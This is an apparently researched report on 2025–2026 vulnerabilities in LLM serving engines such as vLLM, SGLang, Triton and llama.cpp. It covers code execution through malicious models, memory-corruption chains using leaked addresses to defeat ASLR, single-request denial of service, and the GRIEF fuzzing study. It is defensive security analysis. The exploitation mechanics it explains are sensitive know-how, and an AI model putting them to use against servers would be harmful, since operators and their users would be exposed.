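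CERT/CC published this flaw as CVE-2026-5760 on 20 April 2026. The victim had to load a malicious GGUF file, whose chat template ran code when a reranking request arrived. CERT/CC considers servers open to untrusted networks most at risk, but blocking outsiders would not have removed the danger, because a legitimate user's harmless reranking request could also trigger the code. Disabling trust_remote_code would not have been an obvious defence either, since a chat template is an ordinary part of a model and not one of the publisher's Python files.

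CERT/CC published its notice without a patch because SGLang's maintainers had not replied. They merged a fix nine days later, and Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists 0.5.11 as the first safe version. The Hacker News (2026) notes that llama_cpp_python, a Python package for llama.cpp, had a critical flaw of the same kind in 2024, and that vLLM's maintainers had dealt with the same attack surface in late 2025.

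### Someone has to load the model

All these attacks on vLLM, Transformers and SGLang require someone on the victim's side to load the attacker's model. The ratings of the vLLM flaws include this requirement. The 9.8 rating in MITRE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026) is for an attack that needs no action by the victim, which seems inconsistent with having to load the model.

These flaws require the victim to load a malicious model, so an attacker cannot scan the internet for vulnerable servers and take them over one after another, as with an open pickle socket. When CISA assessed CVE-2026-27893 the day after publication, it recorded no exploitation and judged that attackers could not automate the attack. A company that serves one model from an established publisher and changes it twice a year faces little risk from most of these flaws.

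But that company also has little need for trust_remote_code. The setting matters most to people who load models they have no reason to trust, such as researchers comparing new releases or companies that automatically test whatever is released. They meet the precondition every working day, and the setting was supposed to protect them.

Attackers can also quickly get strangers to download a malicious model. Pluto describes a malicious Hugging Face repository, found by the security company HiddenLayer, that reached the top of the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. That figure counts downloads rather than infected users, and the malware ran only if a user started a script by hand. The bypasses in this family remove the need for that step.

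Knowing who published a model gives only limited protection. Siddiq and colleagues consider attackers who upload an altered copy of a popular model, hijack a trusted publisher's account, or tamper with files in transit or in a local cache. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes how Transformers saved one kind of Python file from a repository to disk before asking for consent, and left it on disk if the user refused. The file did not run, but CERT/CC warns that a later, trusted load could pick it up from a reused cache. No patch existed on 1 September, and the affected versions are uncertain because the note lists 4.49.0 to 5.8.1, while CERT/CC's machine-readable copy lists 4.57.0 to 5.16.1.

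An operator can also let others choose which files the server loads. vLLM has an optional feature, off by default, that lets API clients load LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a model, while the server is running. The vLLM maintainers warn against enabling it for untrusted clients.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* advises operators to load only trusted models and to restrict access to outside repositories. People who test unfamiliar models cannot limit themselves to trusted ones. They would be safer assuming that loading a model may run its publisher's code, and loading models on an isolated machine that holds no credentials. Downloading the files first and loading them offline would have stopped the vLLM flaw that fetched code from a second repository, but it would not stop code already in the files from running.

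## Memory errors reached through requests: vLLM, Triton and llama.cpp

An operator who loads only trusted models still has to accept data from users. Even if a program never runs that data as code, a mistake in how it stores the data in memory can let the sender take over the machine. Researchers found such mistakes in vLLM and NVIDIA's Triton in 2025, and in vLLM and llama.cpp in 2026.

### How a memory error becomes code execution

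A program stores data in buffers, which are fixed-size blocks of memory. Many buffers sit side by side in a region called the heap. If a program copies 1,200 bytes into a buffer that holds 1,000, the last 200 overwrite whatever comes next. This is a heap overflow, a common form of out-of-bounds write. In an out-of-bounds read, the program copies more out of a buffer than it holds and may send one user's data to another. In a use-after-free, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains, a program releases memory while other code is still using it. An attacker who fills that memory before the other code uses it again can influence what the program does next.

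A random overwrite usually just crashes the program. But memory also holds the addresses of functions that the program will call later. If an attacker can control what overwrites one of those addresses, the program will run code the attacker has chosen when it next calls that function.

The attacker then has to know where useful code is. Operating systems make this hard with address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which places the parts of a program at different random positions each time it starts. A wrong guess usually crashes the program. But ASLR moves large regions as whole blocks, so one real address shows roughly where many other parts of the program are. Errors that reveal an address are therefore useful to attackers, even though the address does no harm by itself.

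Python checks each position in a list before reading or writing it, so Python programmers rarely see these errors. But Python is too slow to decode video or multiply large arrays, so engines use libraries written in C or C++, where programmers have to add the checks themselves. These libraries usually run inside the engine's own processes, so a mistake in one can expose anything in that process's memory, including users' prompts.

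Languages that normally prevent memory errors often let programmers bypass the protection for speed. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, is written in one such language, Go. According to The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026), Ollama's loader for GGUF model files used Go's "unsafe" package and read past the end of a buffer if a file declared more data than it contained. The extra data, which could include API keys and other users' conversations, was copied into a new model file that the attacker could retrieve. The flaw, CVE-2026-7482, had a severity score of 9.1 although it did not let attackers run code. Version 0.17.1 fixed it.

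### An address in a vLLM error message

CVE-2026-22778, published on 2 February 2026, combined two flaws in how vLLM handled images and video. When the Python image library PIL could not identify a file, its error message included Python's default description of the file object, which gives the object's memory address. vLLM returned this message to whoever had sent the file.

According to NVD, the address leaked in the error message cut the guesses needed to defeat ASLR from 4 billion to about 8. That is a reduction from about 32 bits of uncertainty to 3. If each wrong guess crashed the server and a restart took one minute, guessing would take about eight minutes instead of about 8,000 years.

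The attacker also needed a memory error to exploit. vLLM decodes video with OpenCV, a computer-vision library that includes its own copy of the video software FFmpeg. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* traces the error to FFmpeg's decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format that can also store video frames. The decoder placed each part of a picture where the file specified without checking that it would fit, so a malicious video could overwrite neighbouring memory. Because OpenCV used its own copy of FFmpeg, updating the machine's separate installation would probably not have helped.

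The vLLM maintainers claim that a link to a malicious video can let an attacker run arbitrary commands on the server. Their advisory, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) reproduces, also gives an example of the memory an attacker could target. This suggests that the finders had carried the attack through to code execution. An assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), made the day after publication, recorded no exploitation but rated the attack as automatable.

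The flaw affected versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1, but only in deployments that served a video model. vLLM's optional API key gave those deployments little protection, because an attacker could use a route it did not cover, which explains the score of 9.8. OX Security's headline figure of "millions" of servers is doubtful, since most vLLM servers probably do not handle video. The figure seems to come from vLLM's three million monthly downloads. The flaw also affected other vendors' products. Red Hat was still adding updates for its own software to the CVE record on 29 June, almost five months after the advisory.

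The maintainers removed addresses from error messages and moved to a version of OpenCV with a repaired decoder. Either change would have broken the chain, but the OpenCV update was more important because an overflow could still have crashed the server without a leaked address.

The message cleaning was incomplete. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) reports that the maintainers had applied it at four places in the code that imitates OpenAI's API. Other response paths, including one that imitates Anthropic's API, still sent the raw text. As with trust_remote_code, developers had to remember to add the protection in each place that needed it.

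OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) scores this leak 5.3 and lists 0.23.1rc0 as the fixed version. The lower score is reasonable because the known decoder flaw was gone and an attacker can't do anything with an address alone. But the score can become outdated as soon as someone finds another memory error in the same release, and in August 2026 the maintainers disclosed one that affected some of the same versions.

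The advisory's title describes the original flaw as remote code execution in video processing, but the CVE record reproduced in Lutra Security's *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026) mentions only the leak. An operator triaging a long list by title could easily assume that the 9.8 severity score was a mistake.

### The name of a private memory region in Triton

Six months before the vLLM advisory, the security company Wiz reported a chain of vulnerabilities in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server that also began with an error message, this one revealing a name rather than a memory address.

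Triton runs each model through a backend, a component for models built with a particular framework. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* concerns the Python backend, which some other backends also use internally. This backend's C++ core exchanges data with a separate process that runs the model, using a region of shared memory that both can read and write and that they find by name. The name was long and unpredictable, so outsiders could not normally guess it, but Wiz found that an oversized request could make the backend fail with an error message containing the full name.

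Triton also has a documented feature that lets clients pass inputs and outputs through a shared-memory region, which avoids copying large arrays over the network. Clients identify the region by name. Triton did not check whether the region belonged to the client or to its own backend, so an attacker with the leaked name could use ordinary requests to read and write the backend's private memory without having to defeat ASLR.

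Wiz describes two ways to go from there to code execution. An attacker could corrupt the data structures in the region, some of which contain memory addresses, or forge the internal messages that the backend reads from it. Wiz withheld the details of both and wrote that the chain could "potentially" give an attacker complete control. NVIDIA was similarly cautious in the description in OSV's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), which states that a successful exploit "might lead to" remote code execution, denial of service, data tampering or information disclosure. That list is too broad to give operators much idea of which harm to expect.

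The evidence that the last step works comes mainly from Pwn2Own, a contest in which entrants must demonstrate attacks on real products. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server SharedMemoryManager Error Message Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) describes an error message that leaked sensitive information, which attackers could combine with other flaws to run code as root. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025) covers an out-of-bounds write in the handling of internal messages, an area Wiz had also pointed to. Both notices refer to the same NVIDIA bulletin as Wiz's report. Neither describes a whole attack, but together they are strong evidence that code execution is possible in practice.

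Wiz reported its chain to NVIDIA on 15 May 2025. NVIDIA released the fix, Triton 25.07, 81 days later, on 4 August, and Wiz published its report the same day. Zero Day Initiative reported its leak on 3 June, so at least two groups probably found this weakness within a few weeks of each other.

NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) describes nine CVEs separately, including the three in Wiz's chain. The Hacker News (2025) gives scores of 8.1 and 7.5 for two of the three, and SecurityWeek reports a medium rating for the third. No single rating covers what an attacker could do with all three together. The lack of a combined rating did little harm here because one upgrade fixed them all, but if a vendor fixed such flaws in separate releases, customers might postpone some of the fixes.

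In September, NVIDIA published another flaw, in which an attacker could corrupt memory by finding and accessing the region that the Python backend uses. NVIDIA listed only denial of service as the effect, although a month earlier Wiz had used access to the same kind of region to achieve code execution. NVIDIA may have limited what an attacker could do with that access in the meantime, but its description is too short to confirm this.

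### Arrays that write outside themselves

CVE-2025-62164, published in November 2025, was a flaw in how vLLM handled prompt embeddings, the arrays of numbers that represent a text inside a model. Some applications calculate these themselves and send them in place of the text. The finders of this flaw did not report a leak, whereas Wiz and the finders of the video flaw each needed one.

These arrays are called tensors. A sparse tensor saves space by storing only its nonzero numbers and their positions. To use one, vLLM expanded it into a full array and wrote each number at its stated position. If the sender gave a position outside the array, the number was written elsewhere in memory. PyTorch, the library that does the expansion, can check the positions but skips this by default to save time, and vLLM had not turned the check on. It had turned on the PyTorch option that limits what pickle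 can load, but that option does not check whether the positions are valid.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026) reproduces the advisory, which describes a crash and "potentially" remote code execution in versions from 0.10.2 until 0.11.1. Omri Fainaro and Bary Levy of AXION found the flaw. The advisory identifies the faulty code and explains how the out-of-bounds write occurs, which is good evidence for the crash, but it describes no attack that ran code.

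There are still reasons to take the word "potentially" seriously. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail* lists a "write-what-where condition" among the weakness types, meaning that the attacker chooses both the value and where it is written. This is more useful to an attacker than an overflow that only spills into the next buffer. ASLR would probably still have been an obstacle, but every release with this flaw also returned memory addresses in its image errors. That leak was not yet public, so servers that accepted images were less well protected than they seemed.

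The raters gave the embeddings flaw a score of 8.8, assuming high harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, as if code execution were certain. The score differs from the video flaw's 9.8 only because the raters assumed that an attacker already had some access to the API. The video flaw's raters assumed no prior access, because a default vLLM server has no login. The same default applied to both flaws, so consistent rating would have given both 9.8. *Critical vLLM Flaw Puts AI Systems at Risk of Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2025) called the embeddings flaw critical, a label that the official score did not support but that was arguably right for a default server. The headline's certainty about code execution was harder to justify.

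Version 0.11.1 only turned prompt embeddings off by default and left the missing check uncorrected, according to OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026). Operators who enabled the feature were therefore still vulnerable until the maintainers added the check in 0.13.0. The January advisory for this second fix mentions only denial of service, although it kept the score of 8.8. NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* describes crashes and resource exhaustion, with the "potential for" memory corruption.

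The second fix also had a gap. PyTorch's check has one on/off setting for the whole process. vLLM turned the check on before expanding a tensor and then restored the earlier setting. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73557*, when vLLM handled several embeddings at once, one task could restore the setting while another still depended on the check, so an invalid tensor could get through. The flaw affected versions from 0.20.2rc0 until 0.26.0, again only with prompt embeddings enabled.

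OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) gives this bypass a score of 6.3 and counts only a low harm to availability. A lower score makes sense, because the attacker depends on timing and the operator must have enabled the feature. The low harm is harder to explain, because timing affects how likely the attack is to succeed, not how much damage it does. Once an invalid tensor gets through, vLLM performs the same expansion that led the 2025 raters to assume a complete takeover.

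### Addresses that llama.cpp gives out by design

llama.cpp is itself written in C and C++, so its memory errors are often its own. Its optional RPC server (for "remote procedure call") lets one machine use the GPUs or memory of another to run a model too large for either. On 26 November 2026 the security company VulnCheck published CVE-2026-137567, an out-of-bounds write in this server. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, explains that the server skipped its bounds check for one unusual kind of copy request, so data could land outside the intended buffer. Min P. Hong of the security company SEWORKS found the flaw. It affects builds b11450 to b12657, and the maintainers had released the fix, b12658, two days before the disclosure.

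Clients refer to data on the remote machine by its memory address, and the RPC server sends them the addresses of its buffers on request, so an attacker needs no second flaw to learn one. ASLR therefore gives little protection against anyone who can connect, and the server requires no login. Cleaning up error messages would not fix this, because the developers would have to replace the addresses with reference numbers that mean nothing outside the server and check every number that a client returns.

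ThreatRoundup writes in *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) that attackers can "crash the server or execute code", without the qualifier "potentially". Faisal found no public proof of concept and no reported exploitation, so the claim rests on VulnCheck's analysis. The claim is believable because the attacker can obtain addresses and choose where the write goes. ThreatRoundup lists a severity of 9.3 and Faisal gives 9.8, probably because they use different versions of CVSS.

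NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* describes another, earlier missing bounds check in the same server, fixed in build b8492, which combined with the server's addresses to allow a full ASLR bypass and remote code execution. In August, VulnCheck published a use-after-free in the same server. Lutra Security's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* (2026) describes it as enabling "full remote code execution". Faisal counts the November flaw as the third critical one in this component in about five weeks.

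llama.cpp has also leaked addresses by accident. OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* describes an out-of-bounds read that wrote them into the server's logs. The attacker had to be able to write to the directory where llama.cpp saves its sessions, which makes that leak much harder to use than addresses any client can request.

The llama.cpp maintainers describe the RPC server as "fragile and insecure" in *README.md* and warn users never to run it on an open network or in a sensitive environment. People who run llama.cpp on one machine without this server are not affected. Those who use it depend on a private network for safety, as users of the open pickle sockets did.

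### When a crash is only a crash

Some crashes offer no way to run code. GitLab describes a vLLM flaw in which a prompt embedding sent to certain models made the engine fail an assertion and shut down, without overwriting any memory. By contrast, a crash after an out-of-bounds write means only that this particular write damaged something the program needed, and a more carefully chosen write might not crash it.

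Turning such a write into a working attack used to take an expert a lot of time, so operators could often assume that a "potentially" exploitable bug would probably not be exploited soon. AI has made that assumption unsafe. Hackaday reports that in mid-October 2026 OpenAI used an automated system to look for bugs in the Linux kernel. It found 2,300 candidate bugs, reproduced 1,700 of them and produced 948 working exploits for about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,279 each. The other 752 reproduced bugs did not yield an exploit. The exploits gave full control of the machine to an attacker who could already run code on it. A remote attacker on a serving engine usually has less information, so the success rate does not carry over directly.

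Another case in the same report more closely resembles the flaws in serving engines. Anthropic's Claude wrote a working attack on a use-after-free in the Linux kernel's networking code, which outsiders can reach without logging in. The bug dated back to Linux 4.4, and the fix changed four lines.

Operators can therefore no longer assume that the difficulty of writing an exploit will give them time to respond when an advisory describes memory corruption as a denial of service. They can reduce their exposure to undiscovered errors by leaving prompt embeddings and the RPC server off and serving video models only where users need them.

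## Single requests that stop a vLLM server

An attacker who cannot run code on a vLLM server may still be able to stop it for everyone else, often with one request. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* lists more than 50 vLLM advisories, and roughly half of them describe only denial of service. Most of these flaws come from ordinary programming choices, such as reading a whole file before checking its size. The best defence depends on the cause, and some defences limit what legitimate users can do.

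### No limit on size

In CVE-2025-48956, one HTTP request with an enormous header could use up a vLLM server's memory and crash or freeze it. Headers are lines of information at the start of a request, and vLLM tried to hold them in memory without limiting their length. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2021* (2026) lists every version from 0.1.0 until the fix in 0.10.1.1 as affected. Requiring an API key would not have prevented the attack, because the key arrives in a header and the server has to read the headers before it can check the key.

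Limiting header size has almost no drawback, since no legitimate header comes near the sizes used in the attack. Operators who could not upgrade could put a proxy with its own header limit in front of vLLM.

Images are harder to limit because a small file can expand into a very large picture, so the image library PIL limits the number of pixels it will decode. In CVE-2026-116177, vLLM's code for NVIDIA's Nemotron-VL models changed that limit for the whole process when it started. Requests passing through this code could then make the server allocate memory without bound (Ferris, 2026, *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*). The flaw affected versions from 0.10.2 until 0.25.0. The same kind of mistake undermined the PyTorch check on prompt embeddings.

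Ferris advises operators who cannot upgrade to require a login in front of the API and to restrict who may send images and other media. He dates the patch to the week of 26 October, but 0.25.0 is probably older, because the August advisory on prompt embeddings lists 0.26.0 as its fixed version. If so, operators who upgrade routinely had the fix before they heard about the flaw.

vLLM now rejects images above about 179 million pixels, which would take up roughly 680 megabytes. It also caps the number of alternative answers that one request can ask for. The default cap is 16,384, and vLLM's security guide suggests 64 or 128 for public servers. The high default avoids breaking anyone's existing programs, but it leaves a public server with little protection. A cap of 64 would protect the server and would inconvenience a researcher who wants 1,000 samples of the same answer.

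A server also has to check a limit before doing the work the limit is meant to prevent. Debian's *CVE-2026-55646* describes how vLLM 0.22.0 to 0.23.0 loaded an entire uploaded audio file into memory before checking it against the documented 25-megabyte limit. Version 0.24.0 fixed this.

Even a well-placed limit protects only the routes that use it. vLLM restricted the length of decoded audio in transcription requests but, according to GitLab, not in chat requests, which used the same decoder. Similarly, Intruder, a security company, describes a default limit of 32 video frames that one way of sending video bypassed until version 0.19.0.

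### Work that grows faster than the input

CVE-2025-46560 was a flaw in vLLM's code for Phi-4-multimodal, a Microsoft model that accepts text, images and audio. A placeholder token marks each image or recording in a prompt, and vLLM replaces each placeholder with a run of repeated tokens to reserve space for the data. The code joined lists at each replacement, so it copied the same tokens repeatedly.

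If a program builds a list one item at a time and copies all the existing items at each step, its work grows with the square of the input, which is called quadratic growth. A list of 1,000 items takes about 500,000 copies (1 + 2 + 3 and so on up to 1,000), and a list of 100,000 items takes about 5 billion. The input is 100 times longer, but the work is 10,000 times greater. If the short list takes a hundredth of a second, the long one takes 100 seconds, compared with one second if the work grew in proportion to the input.

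Halving the longest allowed prompt cuts the worst case to a quarter, but it also takes long prompts away from the people who need them. Rewriting the code is a better remedy, since it takes some developer time but takes nothing away from users. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46560* recommends working out all the placeholder positions and lengths in advance, so that the program does not have to keep rebuilding the list. According to Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-46560 vllm*, the flaw was in vLLM for only a few releases, from 0.8.0 until 0.8.5.

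OSV's *CVE-2025-46560* (2025) classifies the flaw as CWE-1333, inefficient regular expressions. The flaw is actually in list handling, but the label does fit several other vLLM flaws. A regular expression describes a text pattern, such as four digits, a dash and two digits. Callers can require the model's answer to match such a pattern, which a library then compiles into a table of states that tracks which characters may come next.

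For some patterns, each added element can double the number of states. Ten such elements give about 1,000 states and thirty give about a billion, so limiting the pattern's length does little to help. The maintainers added a timeout for two of the libraries that vLLM can use to process these patterns, XGrammar and Outlines, but missed a third, lm-format-enforcer, which needed its own advisory. The timeout rejects some legitimate but complicated patterns, and a hostile request can still use processor time until the timeout expires.

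### Storage that nothing clears

Structured output makes answers follow a required pattern or format. Compiling a format takes time, so libraries keep the result in case another request uses the same format. The Outlines library could save its compiled formats on disk, and vLLM turned this on by default without limiting how much the library could save (CVE-2025-29770).

Unlike the other attacks in this section, this one takes many requests, although each can be small and valid. The attacker asks for a slightly different format each time, and each format adds an entry to the disk. If an entry took 100 kilobytes, ten requests a second would add about 86 gigabytes a day. Restarting the server would not help, because the files would still be there.

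XGrammar, vLLM's default library for structured output, had a similar flaw. It cached compiled formats in memory, so a restart cleared them, but operators could not simply switch the cache off because the library required it.

Turning off a cache means recompiling every format each time someone uses it. Capping the cache's size and deleting the oldest entries is usually better, because most applications probably request the same few formats repeatedly and would get nearly the full benefit from even a small cache.

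### Request options that reach internal functions

Callers can send extra options for a model's chat template. In CVE-2025-62426, vLLM passed these options directly to one of its own functions before checking whether the template used them. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2012* (2026) explains that a caller could therefore override the function's internal settings, including one that made it tokenize the text at the wrong time.

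vLLM's API server handles requests on an event loop, a single thread that switches tasks whenever one has to wait. Splitting text into tokens involves no waiting, so when a task does it on the loop, no other task can run there until it finishes. A long enough text therefore stalls all other requests. The server recovers afterwards, unless the attacker sends another request.

The flaw affected versions from 0.5.5 until 0.11.1. The advisory suggests either locking the internal setting to one value or comparing the caller's options with the template before passing them on. Neither change would affect users much, because nobody appeared to be using the setting legitimately.

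Options that people do use are harder to restrict. Some let a caller choose how many frames vLLM takes from a video, which is useful for long recordings. GitLab describes a test on the Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL models in which 74 extra bytes in a request raised the server's peak memory use from 2,271 to 13,629 mebibytes. A separate limit on frame numbers did not cover these options.

By default, vLLM now rejects any request that sets its own media options, and the operator chooses one configuration for everyone. Operators can turn the feature back on if they trust all their clients. The default prevents someone analysing a two-hour video on a shared server from choosing settings to suit it, but it also protects the server from abuse of media options that nobody has yet thought to limit.

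### Errors that stop the engine for everyone

Some requests stop the server without using many resources. Callers can send embeddings in place of images or text. In CVE-2025-62372, vLLM checked how many dimensions an image embedding array had but not their sizes, so it accepted an array with the expected two dimensions but the wrong width. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* (2026), the engine then crashed when it tried to combine the array with the text.

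Models that did not support these embeddings also crashed. Their code correctly found the input invalid, but the check ran inside the engine, where a failure brought down the process. If the API server had run the same check, it could have returned an ordinary error to the caller.

The flaw dates from version 0.5.5, and the maintainers fixed it in 0.11.1. As a workaround before upgrading, operators could set the limit on images and other media per request to zero. The maintainers acknowledge that this defeats the purpose of running a model that can read images.

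A 2026 advisory on structured output identifies three places where an ordinary request for a particular output format could raise an error that vLLM did not catch. The error reached the engine core's main loop, and the engine then marked itself as dead.

Users can also trigger this kind of crash by accident. When one experimental method of speeding up generation was in use, any request with a repetition penalty, a common setting that discourages a model from repeating itself, immediately crashed the engine. An attacker would have needed no skill to stop the server this way.

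The remedy is to isolate errors, so that the engine rejects the faulty request and continues with the others. This is clearly right for a malformed format, but it is riskier once the engine has started work on a request, because a half-finished request can leave shared data inconsistent. Another 2026 advisory on GitLab's list describes an example. vLLM records cached media in two processes, and the two records must match. If vLLM rejected a request at the wrong moment, only one record changed, and a later request for the same media then failed an assertion inside the engine.

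There is thus a reasonable case for stopping the engine when something unexpected happens, because continuing with damaged shared data could give users wrong answers, or possibly one another's data, which may be worse than an interruption. Developers can avoid much of this dilemma by checking requests fully in the API server, before they reach anything shared. This duplicates some checks, and the two sets have to agree. In one flaw, vLLM accepted almost any text as a cache label, but LMCache, the external cache it was using, had stricter rules and raised an error that killed the engine.

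### Control functions that need no key

An attacker may not need a flaw, because vLLM's API key does not protect most of the endpoints that control the engine. The newest edition of vLLM's security guide lists four groups of protected endpoints, those that begin with /v1, /v2, /inference or /cohere. An older edition listed only /v1.

Anyone who can connect to a server that generates text can pause generation, cancel requests in progress, start scaling operations or update the model's weights without a key. Some of these functions probably exist for reinforcement learning, in which a training program repeatedly loads new weights into a running engine. The newest guide lists nine control addresses, up from three in the older one, though part of the increase may reflect more complete documentation.

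Pausing generation is a particularly easy way to deny service. It needs no unusual input, and upgrading does not prevent it because the function is working as intended. Recovery should be quicker than after a crash because a matching function resumes generation.

The unprotected addresses also include a second route to the model, for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker service. Callers can use it to run, without a key, the same requests that need one elsewhere. If outsiders can reach a vLLM server directly, a key is therefore weak protection even against ordinary unauthorized use.

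The maintainers recommend a reverse proxy that forwards only requests for approved addresses. It can also check logins, limit the size of requests and restrict how many each client sends. Operators must maintain the proxy and update its list of approved addresses when they want to offer a new function. The proxy still forwards hostile chat requests unless it examines their contents, which takes more work to set up.

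A proxy protects only the connections that pass through it. Ferris notes that many operators leave vLLM on an internal port, trust everyone on the local network and handle logins in the application built on top of it. An intruder inside such a network can skip the proxy and connect to vLLM directly. vLLM's optional gRPC interface, which programs can also use to call the engine, has its own port and no login. Anyone who can reach that port can pause the engine or shut it down. The interface is off by default, as are the development functions, which can put the engine to sleep or run its internal methods.

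### Which attacks need an account

vLLM has no user accounts of its own, so when a severity rating assumes that an attacker has basic access, the nearest equivalent is a valid API key. The published ratings for the main flaws divide as follows:

| Flaw | Affected versions | Account needed, according to the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Oversized header, CVE-2025-48956 | 0.1.0 until 0.10.1.1 | No |
| Nemotron-VL images, CVE-2026-116177 | 0.10.2 until 0.25.0 | No |
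| Quadratic placeholder handling, CVE-2025-46560 | 0.8.0 until 0.8.5 | Yes |
| Chat template options, CVE-2025-62426 | 0.5.5 until 0.11.1 | Yes |
| Wrongly shaped embeddings, CVE-2025-62372 | 0.5.5 until 0.11.1 | Yes |

The structured-output crashes and the disk cache attack use ordinary API calls, so they need a key wherever the server enforces one.

The "yes" entries are less reassuring than they look. A default vLLM server has no key, so anyone who can connect can attempt all of these attacks. Even with a key set, the chat template flaw was reachable through the endpoint that splits text into tokens, which the key does not cover. According to OSV's record, the API key bypass was also present in every version affected by the three "yes" flaws, so an attacker with direct access to the server may have needed no key for any of them. The people who rated those flaws in 2025 could not have known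 this, because the bypass only became public in June 2026.

Raters can also disagree about the same flaw. Tenable's *CVE-2026-5497* describes the missing limit on video frames as exploitable without authentication and rates it high severity. Intruder lists what appears to be the same flaw under another number and scores it 6.5, the score for this kind of crash when the attacker needs basic access.

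Many people use a model through an application that holds the vLLM key and writes the requests for them. The application blocks attacks that depend on headers or unusual options, provided it does not pass such options along, but it does not block attacks contained in the text or in an uploaded image. GitLab lists a flaw in which plain text that imitated vLLM's image and video placeholders made the server look for media that did not exist, and the resulting error could terminate the worker process. Anyone who could type a message could have triggered this flaw if the application passed the text on unchanged.

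## Valid requests that starve other users: the GRIEF experiments

Most of the attacks on vLLM described so far used unusual input, such as an enormous header or an array of the wrong width, which a better check could reject. Checks help less when each request is valid and the harm comes from how several requests overlap. In 2026, researchers at the University of Maryland and New York University built a tool to look for such cases.

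### What users of one engine share

With continuous batching, a serving engine chooses its batch again at every step. Doubleword's *Scheduling in inference engines* explains that vLLM's scheduler decides how many tokens to process for each request in each pass through the model. A finished request leaves the batch at once, and a waiting one can take its place. But a very long prompt can delay the next token for every other request in the batch.

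Operators can easily miss this. According to the blog tianpan.co (2026), the GPU looks busy, total tokens per second looks respectable, and the long request takes no longer than it would alone. Only the short requests are delayed, and an average over all requests hides the delay.

Users also share the KV cache. AWS Neuron's *Prefill Processing*, part of the documentation for Amazon's AI chips, gives the example of a 15-token prompt whose first 10 tokens match an earlier prompt, so the engine computes only the other five. The engine must match stored results to text correctly every time, because a mistake could mix one request's results into another's answer.

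LoRA adapters are a third resource that users may share. A company might serve one base model with a different adapter for each customer, and SGLang's *LoRA Serving* describes how the engine can apply several adapters, up to a limit, in a single batch. Operators can pin an adapter so that it stays loaded. If pinned adapters filled every place, requests for any other adapter would wait forever, so SGLang always keeps one place free of pinned adapters.

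### How GRIEF looks for trouble

A fuzzer feeds a program many altered inputs and watches for failures. Most fuzzers alter the bytes of a file or the contents of one request. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIEF, a fuzzer whose input is a timed sequence of events from several clients, such as sending a request, cancelling one or dropping a connection. GRIEF changes the timing, adds or removes events, and combines parts of different sequences. For example, it can join a part that fills the cache to one that sends many requests at once. It monitors response times, memory use and cache activity, and keeps the sequences that push the server into unusual states.

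The researchers assume that the attacker is an ordinary API client that chooses its own requests and their timing, but cannot pick a victim, see inside the server or control the scheduler.

Wrong answers are harder to detect than crashes because a model can answer the same prompt in different ways. GRIEF keeps a prompt's text fixed while it changes the timing and the neighbouring requests, so a change in the answer cannot come from the prompt. It then replays the suspicious sequence with the model's randomness turned off. If the answer matches the original, GRIEF drops the case. Otherwise, it finds the first token where the two answers differ and compares how probable each answer's token was in the replay.

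Suppose the original answer had "nine" where the replay has "seven". If the replay gave "seven" a probability of 0.41 and "nine" 0.40, a tiny rounding difference could have swapped them. If the probabilities were 0.98 and 0.001, rounding is a poor explanation. GRIEF measures the gap between the log probabilities, which is about 0.02 in the first case and 6.9 in the second. It dismisses the mismatch when the gap is below a set tolerance and the original token was among the replay's leading candidates.

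If the engine publishes a record of its cache, GRIEF can also look for blocks that the wrong request reused. It reports such a fault only if the fault recurs in at least two thirds of the reruns. This reduces false alarms, but GRIEF will miss real bugs that appear only occasionally.

### Fifteen findings, or thirteen

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, using a model with only half a billion parameters so that each attempt would be quick. They report 15 suspected vulnerabilities, of which maintainers had confirmed 10, and two CVEs. Their table of results breaks the findings down as follows:

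| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Total | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or failed isolation | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

These rows add up to 13. They already include all 10 confirmed findings, so the two missing ones must be unconfirmed. That makes 10 the most reliable of the three figures. "Confirmed" means that maintainers reproduced the problem and accepted it as a bug in the engine, not necessarily that they consider it a security flaw.

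### One client against eight

For the starvation test, Zhao and colleagues connected eight ordinary clients to a vLLM server on one H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. At first these clients completed 3,618 requests, with a median wait of 12.1 milliseconds for the first token. Then a ninth client began sending requests one at a time. Its requests used a combination of options that vLLM documents and accepts, but the researchers withheld the specific combination.

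The ninth client continued for 47 minutes. During that time the other eight received 16 first tokens in total, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds, and then received no more output. The server stayed up and reported no error. After the ninth client stopped, the others completed another 3,552 requests at their original speed. Zhao and colleagues report a 1,361-fold slowdown, which if anything understates the harm because it covers only the few requests that received a first token.

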